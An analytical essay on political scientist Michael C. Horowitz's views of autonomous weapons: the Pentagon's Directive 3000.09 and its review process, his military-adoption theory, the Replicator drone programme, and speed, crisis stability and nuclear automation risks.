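# Michael C. Horowitz on autonomous weapons and military AI

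## Horowitz's career, the meaning of "autonomous weapon" and the theory of military adoption

Michael C. Horowitz is a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies how armed forces adopt new technology, particularly autonomous weapons. From 2022 to 2024 he helped make US policy on these weapons at the Pentagon, where the office he led rewrote Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. Long before that, he had published a theory of why some militaries adopt new ways of fighting and others fail to. Because he has worked inside the kind of organization his theory describes, he knows it unusually well but also has a stake in how its record looks.

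Most of the dates here come from Horowitz's CV. He finished a doctorate in government at Harvard in 2007 and joined Penn the same year. In 2013 he went to the Pentagon's policy office on a fellowship from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank. He became director of Perry World House, Penn's global affairs center, in 2020. In April 2022 he returned to the Pentagon as director of the new Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. In 2023, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Perry World House director returns to Penn* (2024), he became the first deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities, a post that merged his office with one tied to the defense budget. He left in August 2024 and returned to Penn and Perry World House. He also directs CFR's *Defense and National Security Program* and is a senior advisor to WestExec, a Washington consultancy.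 WestExec's *Michael Horowitz* lists him as deputy assistant secretary from 2022 to 2024, without separating that post from his earlier one as office director.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone activates it, it can choose targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator." A semi-autonomous one engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) explains that the two differ in who picks the target. How clever the software is, or whether it learned from data, doesn't matter. Three weapons that Horowitz described to Schneider in the March 2026 podcast interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* are a good test of this distinction.

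The Phalanx is a Gatling gun that defends ships against incoming missiles. If more missiles are coming than the crew can handle, an operator switches on an algorithm, and the gun finds and fires at them by itself. The Phalanx is autonomous in this mode because nobody chooses the individual missiles it fires at. The Pentagon calls it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon because a sailor can watch it work and shut it off.

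By contrast, a radar-homing missile is semi-autonomous because the pilot selects the target, even though the user has less control once the missile is in the air. A pilot who believes that an enemy radar is a legitimate target launches the missile, which flies a certain distance, turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. No one supervises the missile after launch, and Horowitz points out that the radar might be on top of a school. The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, also homes in on radars, but it can search for one that nobody has selected beforehand. Just Security describes it as arguably autonomous for that reason.

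A loitering munition, which flies to an area and searches there for a target, is hard to classify. Horowitz imagines one with an image classifier trained on pictures of Russian tanks. It turns on its seeker over the battlefield and checks one object after another until the classifier finds a Russian tank, which the munition then attacks. Horowitz describes this as autonomous operation, and the definition supports him if the operator's instruction amounts to "any Russian tank in this area." But an operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may also select a group of targets, and the directive gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example. Just Security describes a scenario in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. The directive does not settle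 whether hunting them down one at a time still counts as attacking the group that the commander chose, so the same drone running the same software could be classified as either autonomous or semi-autonomous.

Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown researcher who also worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon, draw a general conclusion from such cases in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published in October 2026. They argue that autonomy is a matter of degree and depends on human choices about a weapon's use as well as on the technology. The Altius drone, made by the defense company Anduril, supports their argument. It can reportedly carry out a whole attack alone, yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final call on each target. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations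 on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* argues that the Pentagon's categories are too imprecise, because C-RAM, a system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, can be semi-autonomous, supervised or autonomous depending on its mode. A spectrum probably describes the machines better, but it is less useful to anyone writing a rule, because a rule needs a threshold. The Pentagon's own requirement of extra review for some autonomous weapons depends on having one.

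The definition also explains why Horowitz dates autonomous weapons to the 1980s, when the Pentagon fielded shipboard guns like the Phalanx and the Army's Patriot missile system. Both can detect an incoming threat and fire at it faster than any person. They mostly follow fixed rules, but they select and engage targets themselves. By Horowitz's count, about 40 militaries have deployed such weapons since then. Older weapons could steer themselves but relied on people to choose their targets. During the Vietnam War, for example, American bombs guided themselves onto bridges that people had already identified as targets.

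The history is sound, but forty years of using guns that fire at missiles closing on a ship is thin evidence about a drone that must tell a tank from a tractor in a village. The guns have a narrow class of targets and usually few civilians nearby. Horowitz partly concedes this. He says AI researchers are troubled by the idea of a machine deciding who lives and who dies, and he finds it hard to word a restriction that addresses this worry without also covering weapons that most people accept.

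### Adoption capacity

If autonomous weapons are 40 years old, something must explain why militaries differ so much in what they do with them. *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz's prize-winning first book, offers a general theory, which he calls adoption capacity. The theory holds that a military adopts an innovation if it can pay for it and make the organizational changes it requires.

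The first demand is the innovation's financial intensity, which depends on what each unit costs and whether the underlying technology has civilian uses. Stealth aircraft have high financial intensity because they are very expensive and, with no commercial market for stealth, armed forces have to pay for the research themselves. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are We Ready?* interview of November 2025, Horowitz said this was why the United States gained such a large advantage from being first with stealth.

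The second is the amount of organizational capital required, meaning the ability to change how a force trains, promotes and fights while the change still matters. Nobody can observe that directly, so the book uses three stand-ins:

- **Experimentation:** how much a military invests in research and in trying things out.
- **Critical task focus:** how narrowly it defines its job. A navy that exists to control the sea can accept a new tool more easily than one that exists to sail battleships.
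- **Organizational age:** older bureaucracies have had longer to accumulate people who can block change.

The predictions come from combining the two demands. When both are low, an innovation spreads fast and being first brings little advantage. When an innovation is expensive but easy to absorb, rich states adopt it and the existing ranking of powers mostly holds. A cheap innovation that requires upheaval favors newcomers, and a leading power can fall behind even if it is rich. When both demands are high, few states adopt the innovation, and the early adopters keep their advantage for a long time. Other states have to ally with an adopter, find a cheaper way to counter the innovation, or stay neutral.

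Carrier warfare, one of the book's cases, required both money and organizational change. Britain invented the aircraft carrier but, according to Horowitz, treated it as a spotter for the battleship. The American and Japanese navies made carrier aircraft their striking arm, which required new tactics, new careers for officers and years of exercises, in addition to paying for the ships. By 1942 they were fighting battles in which the opposing ships never came within sight of each other. Few other navies built a carrier fleet. After the war, America's allies relied on its carriers, while the Soviet Union put much of its naval effort into submarines and missiles that could sink carriers.

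That fits the theory well, but geography would predict some of it too. Britain expected to fight much of its naval war within reach of airfields on land, while Japan and the United States faced each other across the Pacific. Horowitz also cites the British warships that Japanese naval aircraft sank near Singapore in 1941 as an example of a leading power's complacency. Those aircraft flew from land bases, so the episode is evidence about air power, not about carriers. The concept of organizational capital can also become circular if an analyst infers that a military had plenty of it because the military succeeded. The three stand-ins guard against this only if the analyst scores them without looking at the outcome.

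### AI as something like electricity

Horowitz applied the theory to AI in a 2018 article, "Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power." He argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the combustion engine, and that it makes little sense to think of it as a weapon. He kept to this view in office. In *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy*, the transcript of a January 2024 event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, he began his list of military uses with the back office, where the Army was trying out AI to assemble files for promotion boards. He then listed intelligence, help for leaders who must decide quickly, and autonomy in weapons.

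A lasting lead is therefore unlikely. Companies develop AI for civilian markets much larger than the military one, so rivals can buy or imitate much of it, and the advantage depends on who reorganizes around it best. Horowitz's precedent is Prussia, which beat France in 1870 with the railroad, the rifle and the telegraph, none of which it had invented. A technology that raises a country's productivity also gradually raises what the country can spend on its forces. The 2018 article made an exception for military applications with no civilian counterpart, which should spread slowly and favor whoever can pay for them. Some AI forecasters expect a far bigger exception, in which the first developer of superintelligence locks out the rest, but Horowitz and Kahn have disputed this in a separate essay. Horowitz thinks the first mover's advantage is small for most of today's military technology, and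 he has said that this makes him nervous for America.

### The Pentagon as a test

Cheap drones illustrate what makes Horowitz nervous. Military planners used to choose between a few accurate weapons and many inaccurate ones. Almost any country can now have accurate weapons in large numbers, which Horowitz calls "precise mass", because precision guidance is about 50 years old, commercial factories can make the hardware, and software does some of the flying. Some militant groups have precise mass too. For almost two years the Houthis in Yemen fired drones worth $20,000 to $50,000 at American ships in the Red Sea, and the Navy shot back with missiles that cost about $2 million each, 40 to 100 times as much. That ratio alone exaggerates the problem, since each missile may also have saved a ship. The supply of missiles is the greater worry, especially against an enemy that could build millions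 of drones, as Russia and Ukraine now do.

The moderator at the 2024 event asked Horowitz how the Pentagon rated on his own theory. He answered that its capacity to adopt AI and autonomy was "improving" but that it had more work to do. In line with his book, he cited a record budget for research and testing, a new office to speed up the use of AI, and the promotion of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings in commercial technology, to report directly to the secretary. These are all inputs, which an official speaking for the department could be expected to stress, and they do not show whether the troops would end up with different weapons.

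Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks launched the Replicator program in August 2023 to field "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems, ones cheap enough to lose, within 18 to 24 months. The Pentagon had China in mind as the adversary. Horowitz, whose office helped match the choice of systems to the defense strategy, called Replicator a trial of the Pentagon's processes as much as a purchase, and said in January 2024 that it was on track. Later that year, U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024) still gave August 2025 as the deadline.

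Several current and former officials suggested to DefenseScoop (2025) that the troops had hundreds of drones by then, and the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) cites a former official who said much the same. The exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025). The former director of the program's first phase nevertheless declared "mission accomplished" to Maher (2025), in *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*. Much of the disagreement is about what to count, as MeriTalk reported hundreds of drones delivered and thousands more on contract. But the goal was to field the drones, and by that standard Replicator missed its target by a wide margin.

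In the 2025 CFR interview, Horowitz said that Replicator had "some successes." He noted criticism of its technologies and its funding, and said that he had argued for ten times the money. He graded the Pentagon's overall adoption of new technology at C+ to B-. The complaint about money fits poorly with his theory, because if precise mass is cheap enough for the Houthis, a lack of funds should not stop the United States. His fuller explanation fits better. He says that for 40 years most of the budget has gone to small numbers of superb and costly systems, such as the F-35 fighter and the aircraft carrier, and that an institution built around them has trouble changing. He would keep some of them as part of a "high-low mix," with a few survivable systems that last for decades and large numbers of cheap ones that the military replaces often, which would let it take more risks in developing them.

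*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) also attributes the barriers mainly to the organization. Steckler draws on service as an Army aviation officer and on interviews with Pentagon, Ukrainian and industry experts. Steckler finds that decades of military preeminence have left entrenched habits, slow bureaucratic processes and a weakened industrial base, which is close to what Horowitz's theory would predict for an old and successful organization. Other obstacles fit the theory less neatly. Drones still need considerable piloting, and building them in bulk would require substitutes for Chinese components. Those substitutes do not yet exist, and neither money nor flexibility can produce them quickly. Steckler expects that a major war would remove most of the barriers, but possibly too late to help.

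The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has found both delay and haste at the Pentagon. Jamison (2026) reports in *GAO Urges Navy to Accelerate Robotic, Autonomous Systems Development* that the Navy has yet to complete reforms it set out for unmanned systems in 2021. The auditors also found that staff cuts in testing oversight had let weapons reach the troops with undocumented shortfalls, according to Scanlon (2026) in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The second finding should worry Horowitz more, because he relies on testing to keep unreliable autonomous weapons out of service.

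The Pentagon has kept Replicator's goal but changed the organizations that pursue it. In 2025 it moved Replicator to a new autonomous warfare group under Special Operations Command. Under a separate program, Drone Dominance, it plans to buy about 60,000 small drones (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*). In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained a memo of November 30 that sets October 1, 2027 as the date for an initial operating capability and calls for directions to the services on careers in robotics. In the terms of the 2010 book, the Pentagon is trying to get around an old organization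 by founding a young one whose critical task is unmanned warfare. Congress must authorize a new combatant command. If it doesn't, the memo's fallback is for Hegseth to delegate the authority he already has.

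## Human judgment over the use of force and Directive 3000.09

A command for unmanned warfare will need rules about what people must still decide. Horowitz has worked on that question since at least 2015, when he and Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who had led the drafting of the original Directive 3000.09, analyzed the phrase "meaningful human control." Campaigners wanted governments to make it the standard in a treaty on autonomous weapons, but its meaning was unsettled. Horowitz and Scharre started from weapons that armed forces already used and proposed three conditions:

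- The people using a weapon make informed, conscious decisions about its use.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to judge whether the attack is lawful.
- Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators have the training to control it.

These conditions are fairly permissive. A radar-homing missile can meet them even though nobody can call it back, as long as the pilot had good reason to expect an enemy radar where the missile was going. The US government still rejects the phrase. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that the phrase implies closer supervision than many existing guided weapons receive, let alone unguided ones. That is true only if the phrase is read more strictly than he and Scharre had proposed, but a government that signs a treaty cannot be sure which reading other countries will hold it to.

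"Human in the loop" usually means that a person approves each engagement. Horowitz would drop the phrase for autonomous weapons, because it suggests continuous oversight that even ordinary missiles lack after launch. The directive instead requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Horowitz interprets this to mean that an accountable person must make an informed decision before using force. That person may be a commander who authorizes a mission long before the weapon finds a target. The directive's glossary does not define "appropriate levels," so officials must decide case by case how much human judgment a weapon needs.

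### How the 2023 directive works

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but not cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions or unarmed vehicles. Every weapon it covers must pass realistic tests, including tests against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or stop or ask for more instructions.

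Senior review comes on top of this. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need it. Autonomous weapons do, with three exceptions:

- weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks
- weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment

The two defensive exceptions apply only if an operator can intervene and the weapon fires at equipment. A supervised gun that shoots down rockets over a base is therefore exempt, as is the Phalanx at sea, but the Army would need a review before letting the same gun select attackers on foot. A loitering munition sent after any tank of a particular model also needs review, because the glossary does not count a model of tank as a "specific target group."

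Three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. Under the 2023 text, requests go to the attention of the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, the post Horowitz held.

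At the development stage the officials look mainly at designs and plans. They check seven things:

- The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment.
- The weapon will keep to its limits of time and place.
- The design and the plan for using it account for risks to people and objects that are not targets.
- Safety and security features make failures less likely and less harmful.
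- The developers have a plan for realistic testing.
- Any AI will follow the Pentagon's ethical principles.
- Lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

Before fielding, the officials require tests showing how the weapon performs under realistic conditions and that programmers can quickly correct unintended behavior. Operators need training and controls they can understand, and someone must monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings or data that could make it fail. Lawyers must also have finished their review. A later version that differs substantially in its algorithms, missions, targets or environment goes through both stages again.

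Any of the four officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review for urgent military need. The waiver clause does not affect the services' separate duty to have lawyers examine each weapon. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a legislative text from the U.S. Congress, requires the secretary of defense to give notice of such waivers.

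### What changed from 2012

The revision was modest. Horowitz told reporters it was "not a major policy change," according to Breaking Defense (2023), and Human Rights Watch (2023), a critic of the policy, agreed that the new text did not radically change the old one. The directive grew from 15 pages to 24, by Breaking Defense's later count. The additions included the AI ethical principles that the Pentagon had adopted in 2020, a flowchart for determining whether a weapon needs review, and a working group to support the reviewers and advise the services. The 2012 definition quoted by FAS used the term "human operator." The 2023 version uses only "operator," but its glossary defines an operator as a person.

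Pentagon rules require directives to be reviewed every ten years, so a decision was due anyway. In his January 2024 interview at CSIS, Horowitz called the revision "mostly a good governance move." People outside the Pentagon thought it might be "building killer robots in the basement," while some inside thought the directive prohibited autonomous weapons. Lawfare also describes leaders who saw the 2012 review as a bureaucratic barrier. Clearer wording was meant to correct misunderstandings both inside and outside the Pentagon.

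### Three myths

It did not fully work. By May 2025 Horowitz was attacking three myths that he thought were still slowing the military down.

The directive bans no type of weapon, though some people believed that it bans some or all autonomous weapons. Reviewers can reject a particular weapon, and one that nobody could use lawfully would fail the legal review, but Horowitz points out that this legal requirement applies to every weapon, autonomous or not.

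The words "human in the loop" do not appear in the directive, although others believed that it requires one. Horowitz writes that the omission was intentional. When a crew uses the Phalanx in automatic mode, the human judgment lies in the command decision to defend the ship with it and in the sailor's decision to flip the switch. Horowitz attributes part of the confusion to senior officials, who sometimes describe policies that do not exist. One Air Force official spoke of a commitment to "meaningful human control," a phrase that the US government opposes.

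Nuclear weapons are the exception. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the official statement of US nuclear policy, commits the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using them. Horowitz finds the wording awkward but defensible, given how destructive the weapons are and how important it is to be clear that the decision belongs to the president. The word "informing" extends the commitment to critical steps in advising the president, as well as those in carrying out the decision.

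The remaining myth is that the directive restricts research, prototyping and experiments. Horowitz says nothing in it regulates them, which is slightly too strong. Engineers can experiment without senior review, which begins only when a weapon is about to enter formal development. But the directive applies to the design and testing of weapons, and a prototype counts as fielded once troops have it for operational use. A unit could try out an autonomous drone on a test range without senior officials' approval, but using it in war would require that approval or a waiver.

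### Judgment in harder cases

If human judgment does not mean approving each shot, it should still be possible to say where people exercise it and what would count as too little. Horowitz tests the idea on three weapons that are harder cases than the Phalanx.

Horowitz begins with a future air-to-air missile for places where jamming has cut communications. A commander has authorized the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then turns on its seeker, looks for a target with a computer-vision algorithm and destroys what it identifies. Nobody can overrule it. He compares it to the AIM-120, a radar-guided missile already in service, and says that the difference is a smarter seeker. The comparison omits a condition in the directive, under which a missile that locks on after launch is semi-autonomous only if its users employ tactics that make it likely that the seeker will detect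 only the targets they selected. The operator of the AI missile may be making a different judgment, that a whole stretch of sky contains only enemy aircraft. That is still a real judgment, and it may be an easy one over a closed war zone.

The next case is a successor to the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside a human pilot who oversees their use of force. Horowitz imagines a second generation authorized to identify enemy bombers and launch missiles at them by itself. The commander who approved the mission is responsible for the results. The human decision now comes earlier and is less specific about each shot. It is reasonable only if testing has shown that the software can tell a bomber from other aircraft, a condition Horowitz includes.

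Horowitz is most doubtful about an autonomous tank. It would meet so many kinds of targets and situations that it would be among the hardest weapons to build and test, so he expects it to have close human oversight and a narrow mission unless AI improves substantially. As a rule of thumb, he considers autonomy easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield. It is easier to justify against ships and planes than against people, and the hardest task is deciding whether a particular person is a combatant.

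Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, draws a similar line but thinks it is permanent. Ramos led a Ranger platoon in a 27-hour battle in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in, so Ramos authorized fire, which hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, and that AI might have caught the contradictions that day, but argues that in close combat on the ground, software can only compute probabilities and cannot judge a person's intent, however much data it has.

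The story shows human judgment failing when every source agreed, but it gives no direct evidence that a machine would have done worse. It is better evidence for accountability, since Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision had been his own. Horowitz's position seems safer here because it depends on test results and can change with them.

Requiring "human judgment" settles little by itself. A commander could authorize the missile, the jet or the tank, so the requirement cannot explain why Horowitz accepts one and hesitates over another. The difference comes from testing. Someone who sends out a weapon without good evidence of how it will behave where it is used is guessing, even if the paperwork names a responsible officer.

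Good evidence about an AI model is hard to keep current. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, point out that militaries will want to retrain models on new battlefield data, that even small changes in training can alter a model's behavior, and that testing one version can take longer than developing the next. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defense firms so that the evidence for a review accumulates during development. This could save time, but it would still require capable testers, which makes the cuts to the Pentagon's testing oversight more worrying.

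### The review in practice

Horowitz has described the senior review in two different ways. In January 2024, as an official, he called it "a huge bureaucratic lift" and offered that as proof of how seriously the Pentagon took safety. In May 2025, out of office, he called it "a simple checklist" based on existing rules. Both can be true, since a short list of questions may still need two rounds of signatures from very busy senior officials. But he was reassuring the public the first time and encouraging hesitant weapons developers the second, and he gave each audience an incomplete description. The checklist is also less simple than he suggested, because one of its questions, whether the weapon works against an enemy who adapts, could take years of trials to answer.

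A record of reviews would show which description is more accurate. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo a review. There is little later evidence. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been or would be reviewed. In June 2026 DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* still described the department as "largely unforthcoming."

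The 2019 statement could mean that no one had proposed a weapon that needed review, that the exemptions covered everything, or that the prospect of review scared developers off, as Horowitz's account of the myths would suggest. Without even a count of applications, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. They also cannot tell whether the review has ever stopped a bad weapon.

### Human Rights Watch and the question of trust

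Human Rights Watch acknowledged that the 2023 directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but called it an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons. The International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School, which co-wrote the critique, said in *New US policy on autonomous weapons flawed* that the directive could facilitate the development of these weapons when it should control that development.

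Horowitz accepts that the directive facilitates autonomous weapons, and he praises it for doing so while making sure that the military can use them effectively and legally. His disagreement with critics is therefore mostly about whether facilitating these weapons is a good thing. He argues that the law of war already applies to every weapon and that the review requires officials to check compliance. He also argues that militaries have the strongest reason of anyone to want reliable weapons, since their own people's lives depend on them.

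The second reply is stronger for some failures than for others. Commanders will not want a drone that might attack their own base, but they may accept one that reliably destroys tanks and occasionally hits a farmer's tractor. The farmer's main protections are the law and the directive's requirement to account for risks to non-targets, and both depend on the Pentagon to apply them. Human Rights Watch's point about durability also holds even if everyone acts in good faith, because the directive binds only the Defense Department, which can waive the required review or rewrite the directive, whereas a government cannot change a treaty alone.

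In the March 2026 interview, Schneider pressed Horowitz on whether the Pentagon would obey the law. Schneider described a defense secretary who tells commanders to kill everyone on a boat, with no inspector general left to object, and asked how far a company selling to the Pentagon could rely on its rules. Horowitz answered, "That's not an AI issue then." He called it an issue of the Pentagon following the law and said it would be a reason not to do business with the Pentagon at all. He had explained earlier that the directive governs how weapons are developed and fielded, while the law of war and separate Pentagon guidance keep people involved in decisions to use force.

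Horowitz is right that an unlawful order is equally unlawful whether a rifleman or a drone carries it out. But a rifleman can refuse the order or testify about it later. Autonomous weapons reduce the number of people who can do either, so they can make an existing problem with the law worse. The problem matters more for Horowitz's standard than for one that requires a person to approve each attack, because his relies heavily on holding commanders responsible.

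By June, Horowitz had conceded part of this. He and Nguyen each assessed a new presidential memorandum in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz wrote that human accountability works only if the people enforcing it "respect institutional checks and balances," and that the White House had spent eighteen months showing that it believed executive power has no constraints.

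### The 2026 rewrite

President Trump signed the memorandum, NSPM-11, on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that, but it did not specify any changes. Its general policy could support either looser or stricter rules, because it requires agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and also to test AI systems rigorously and keep them controllable.

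*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) described the memorandum as a "sweeping revision" of Biden-era guardrails. Horowitz saw "more continuity than change" and thought an update made sense given the pace of technology, but said everything depended on its substance. One proposal, from CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, is that the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. This would greatly expand the scope of the 2023 directive, which does not apply to systems that are not weapons.

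Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, warned in a letter of June 12 that the United States could lose access to bases in allied countries if a hastily fielded weapon caused an accident, which would give enemies a reason to cause such an accident on purpose (Gallego, 2026). He asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the new version of the directive would prevent friendly fire.

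The deadline passed on September 3, apparently without a new directive. On September 23, Wood and Hamilton still described the two-stage review as current policy and revision as a proposal. No revised text seems to have become public by early December. The Pentagon could have finished one without releasing it, but until one appears, the 2023 version is the only guide to the rules.

Even the Pentagon does not describe that version accurately. In June an official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities." The directive contains no such requirement, and under its definition an autonomous weapon can choose and attack targets with no more human involvement after activation. The official's statement could be true if "in the loop" only means that a person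 switched the weapon on, but the public would reasonably take it to mean much more. Horowitz objects to the phrase for this reason.

Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very concerned about the rewrite, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He would rather see Congress pass a law that "enshrines the centrality of the human" in decisions to use force. The Senate's version of the annual defense bill, which had not reached the floor as of June, would partly do this. It would bar the military from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, and from planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment." It would also write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its safety tests with Congress.

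A statute would be harder to undo than a directive, which the Pentagon can reissue by itself. But the bill borrows the directive's phrase without defining it, so the executive branch would still decide what is "appropriate." The reporting requirements may matter more, because they would give Congress some evidence about how these weapons perform.

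## Speed, crisis stability and arms control

Directive 3000.09 binds only the United States, as would any law Congress passed to strengthen it. Even a weapon that works as intended and breaks no law can make war more likely because of how other countries act when they expect to face it. Horowitz examined this problem in a 2019 article, "When Speed Kills," and in several related papers with co-authors. He also gave a talk on the subject, which the British research institute GovAI summarized in *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*. He was concerned that autonomous weapons may act faster than weapons under closer human control and may leave people with less control over what happens in battle. These concerns are connected because a force gains the most speed when nobody has to approve each step.

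Speed could feed an arms race, because no military wants to be the slower side. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, once asked how the United States should respond if its competitors' machines made faster decisions, even bad ones. Horowitz and Scharre quote him in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS. They thought talk of an AI arms race was overblown, since military spending on AI was still modest, but they worried that countries would cut testing short to keep up. Because software makes a rival's strength harder to judge, each side may also misjudge how far ahead the other is.

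An adversary cannot see what software will do, so automating retaliation may not make a deterrent threat more credible, even if it removes the leader who could back down. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) compare this to a game of chicken in which a driver tears out the steering wheel but cannot throw it out of the window, so the other driver doesn't know that the first can no longer swerve.

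Speed affects crisis stability, the condition in which neither side has a strong incentive to strike first, by making governments fear a quick defeat. *Risky Business*, a seminar report from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, records Horowitz's warning that fighting at machine speed can bring a faster defeat as well as a faster victory. A government that fears losing before it has time to think may put its forces on higher alert, let field commanders launch without asking, or attack first.

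Once a war has begun, the loss of control matters more. Militaries want autonomy partly so that drones can keep fighting after jamming cuts their radio links, but then nobody can recall them. A ceasefire could fail because one side's weapons keep attacking. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that this is a new form of an old problem. British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans in 1815 after their governments had signed a peace treaty, because the news traveled slowly.

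Any very fast weapon would have some of these effects. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, gives the example of hypersonic missiles, which also leave leaders little time to respond. He considers AI unique in combining speed with overconfidence and with handing judgment to an algorithm. Although the 2019 title emphasizes speed, on this account the loss of control is more distinctive, because a person still decides to launch a hypersonic missile.

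### A crisis over a reef

Suppose countries A and B claim the same reef, and A patrols it with autonomous boats. A human captain would understand an order to defend the claim without starting a war, but software needs a rule, such as firing on any foreign vessel that comes within a kilometer and ignores a warning. One night a supply ship from B loses power and drifts over the line. Jamming has cut A's link to its boats, so nobody can intervene, and one of them fires. B's own autonomous boats fire back within seconds, and several vessels sink before either president hears about it.

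B now has to work out whether A meant to attack. A blames its software, which B cannot check. A also orders its boats to stop, but the order does not reach them, and B takes the continued firing as proof that A is lying. B's generals warn that A's machines could destroy B's air defenses within the hour, and they want to hit A's command posts first.

If A had used crewed boats with very fast missiles, the fighting could have been just as quick and B's generals just as alarmed. But a captain might have recognized a ship in distress, and B would have known that a person chose to fire. Autonomy makes this crisis worse mainly by making the initial mistake more likely and A's intent less clear afterward.

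The argument is weakest in the step from the incident to a war. Horowitz and Scharre accept that people would usually still decide how to respond, and leaders may find it easier to hold back when only machines have been lost. After Iran shot down a US drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the expected deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. Restraint would be harder at the reef because the supply ship had a crew.

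### Why an insecure nuclear power might automate

The temptation to strike first is most dangerous between nuclear powers. Horowitz and colleagues argue that a country is more likely to accept risky automation if it doubts that its nuclear forces would survive an attack. Their argument depends on two possible errors: a false alarm, which could start a war by mistake, and a missed attack, which could leave a country unable to retaliate. A country with submarines that would survive can wait and check a warning, while one without a secure force has more reason to fear missing an attack, and so to want faster warning and quicker launch procedures. Horowitz and colleagues cite evidence that Chinese officials worry more about missing an attack, and American officials more about false alarms.

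The authors look for this danger in early warning and command, in uncrewed vehicles that carry nuclear weapons, and in conventional forces. Most of their historical cases concern warning and command:

- In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way, with the highest level of confidence. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, put the odds that the attack was real at about even and reported a malfunction. He was right.
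- The Soviet Union reportedly built Perimeter, a system to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. Once someone had activated it, sensors looked for nuclear explosions. If they found one and contact with the General Staff had failed, the system passed launch authority to officers in a bunker. Accounts differ on how automatic it was and whether it ever entered service.
- A KGB computer program called VRYAN tracked the balance of power to warn when the Soviet Union might need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to send in data that fit their leaders' fears, and the program's results then reinforced those fears. They peaked in 1983 during a NATO exercise, Able Archer.
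- In 2003 crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq. People had the final say over firing but trusted the system's mistaken signals.

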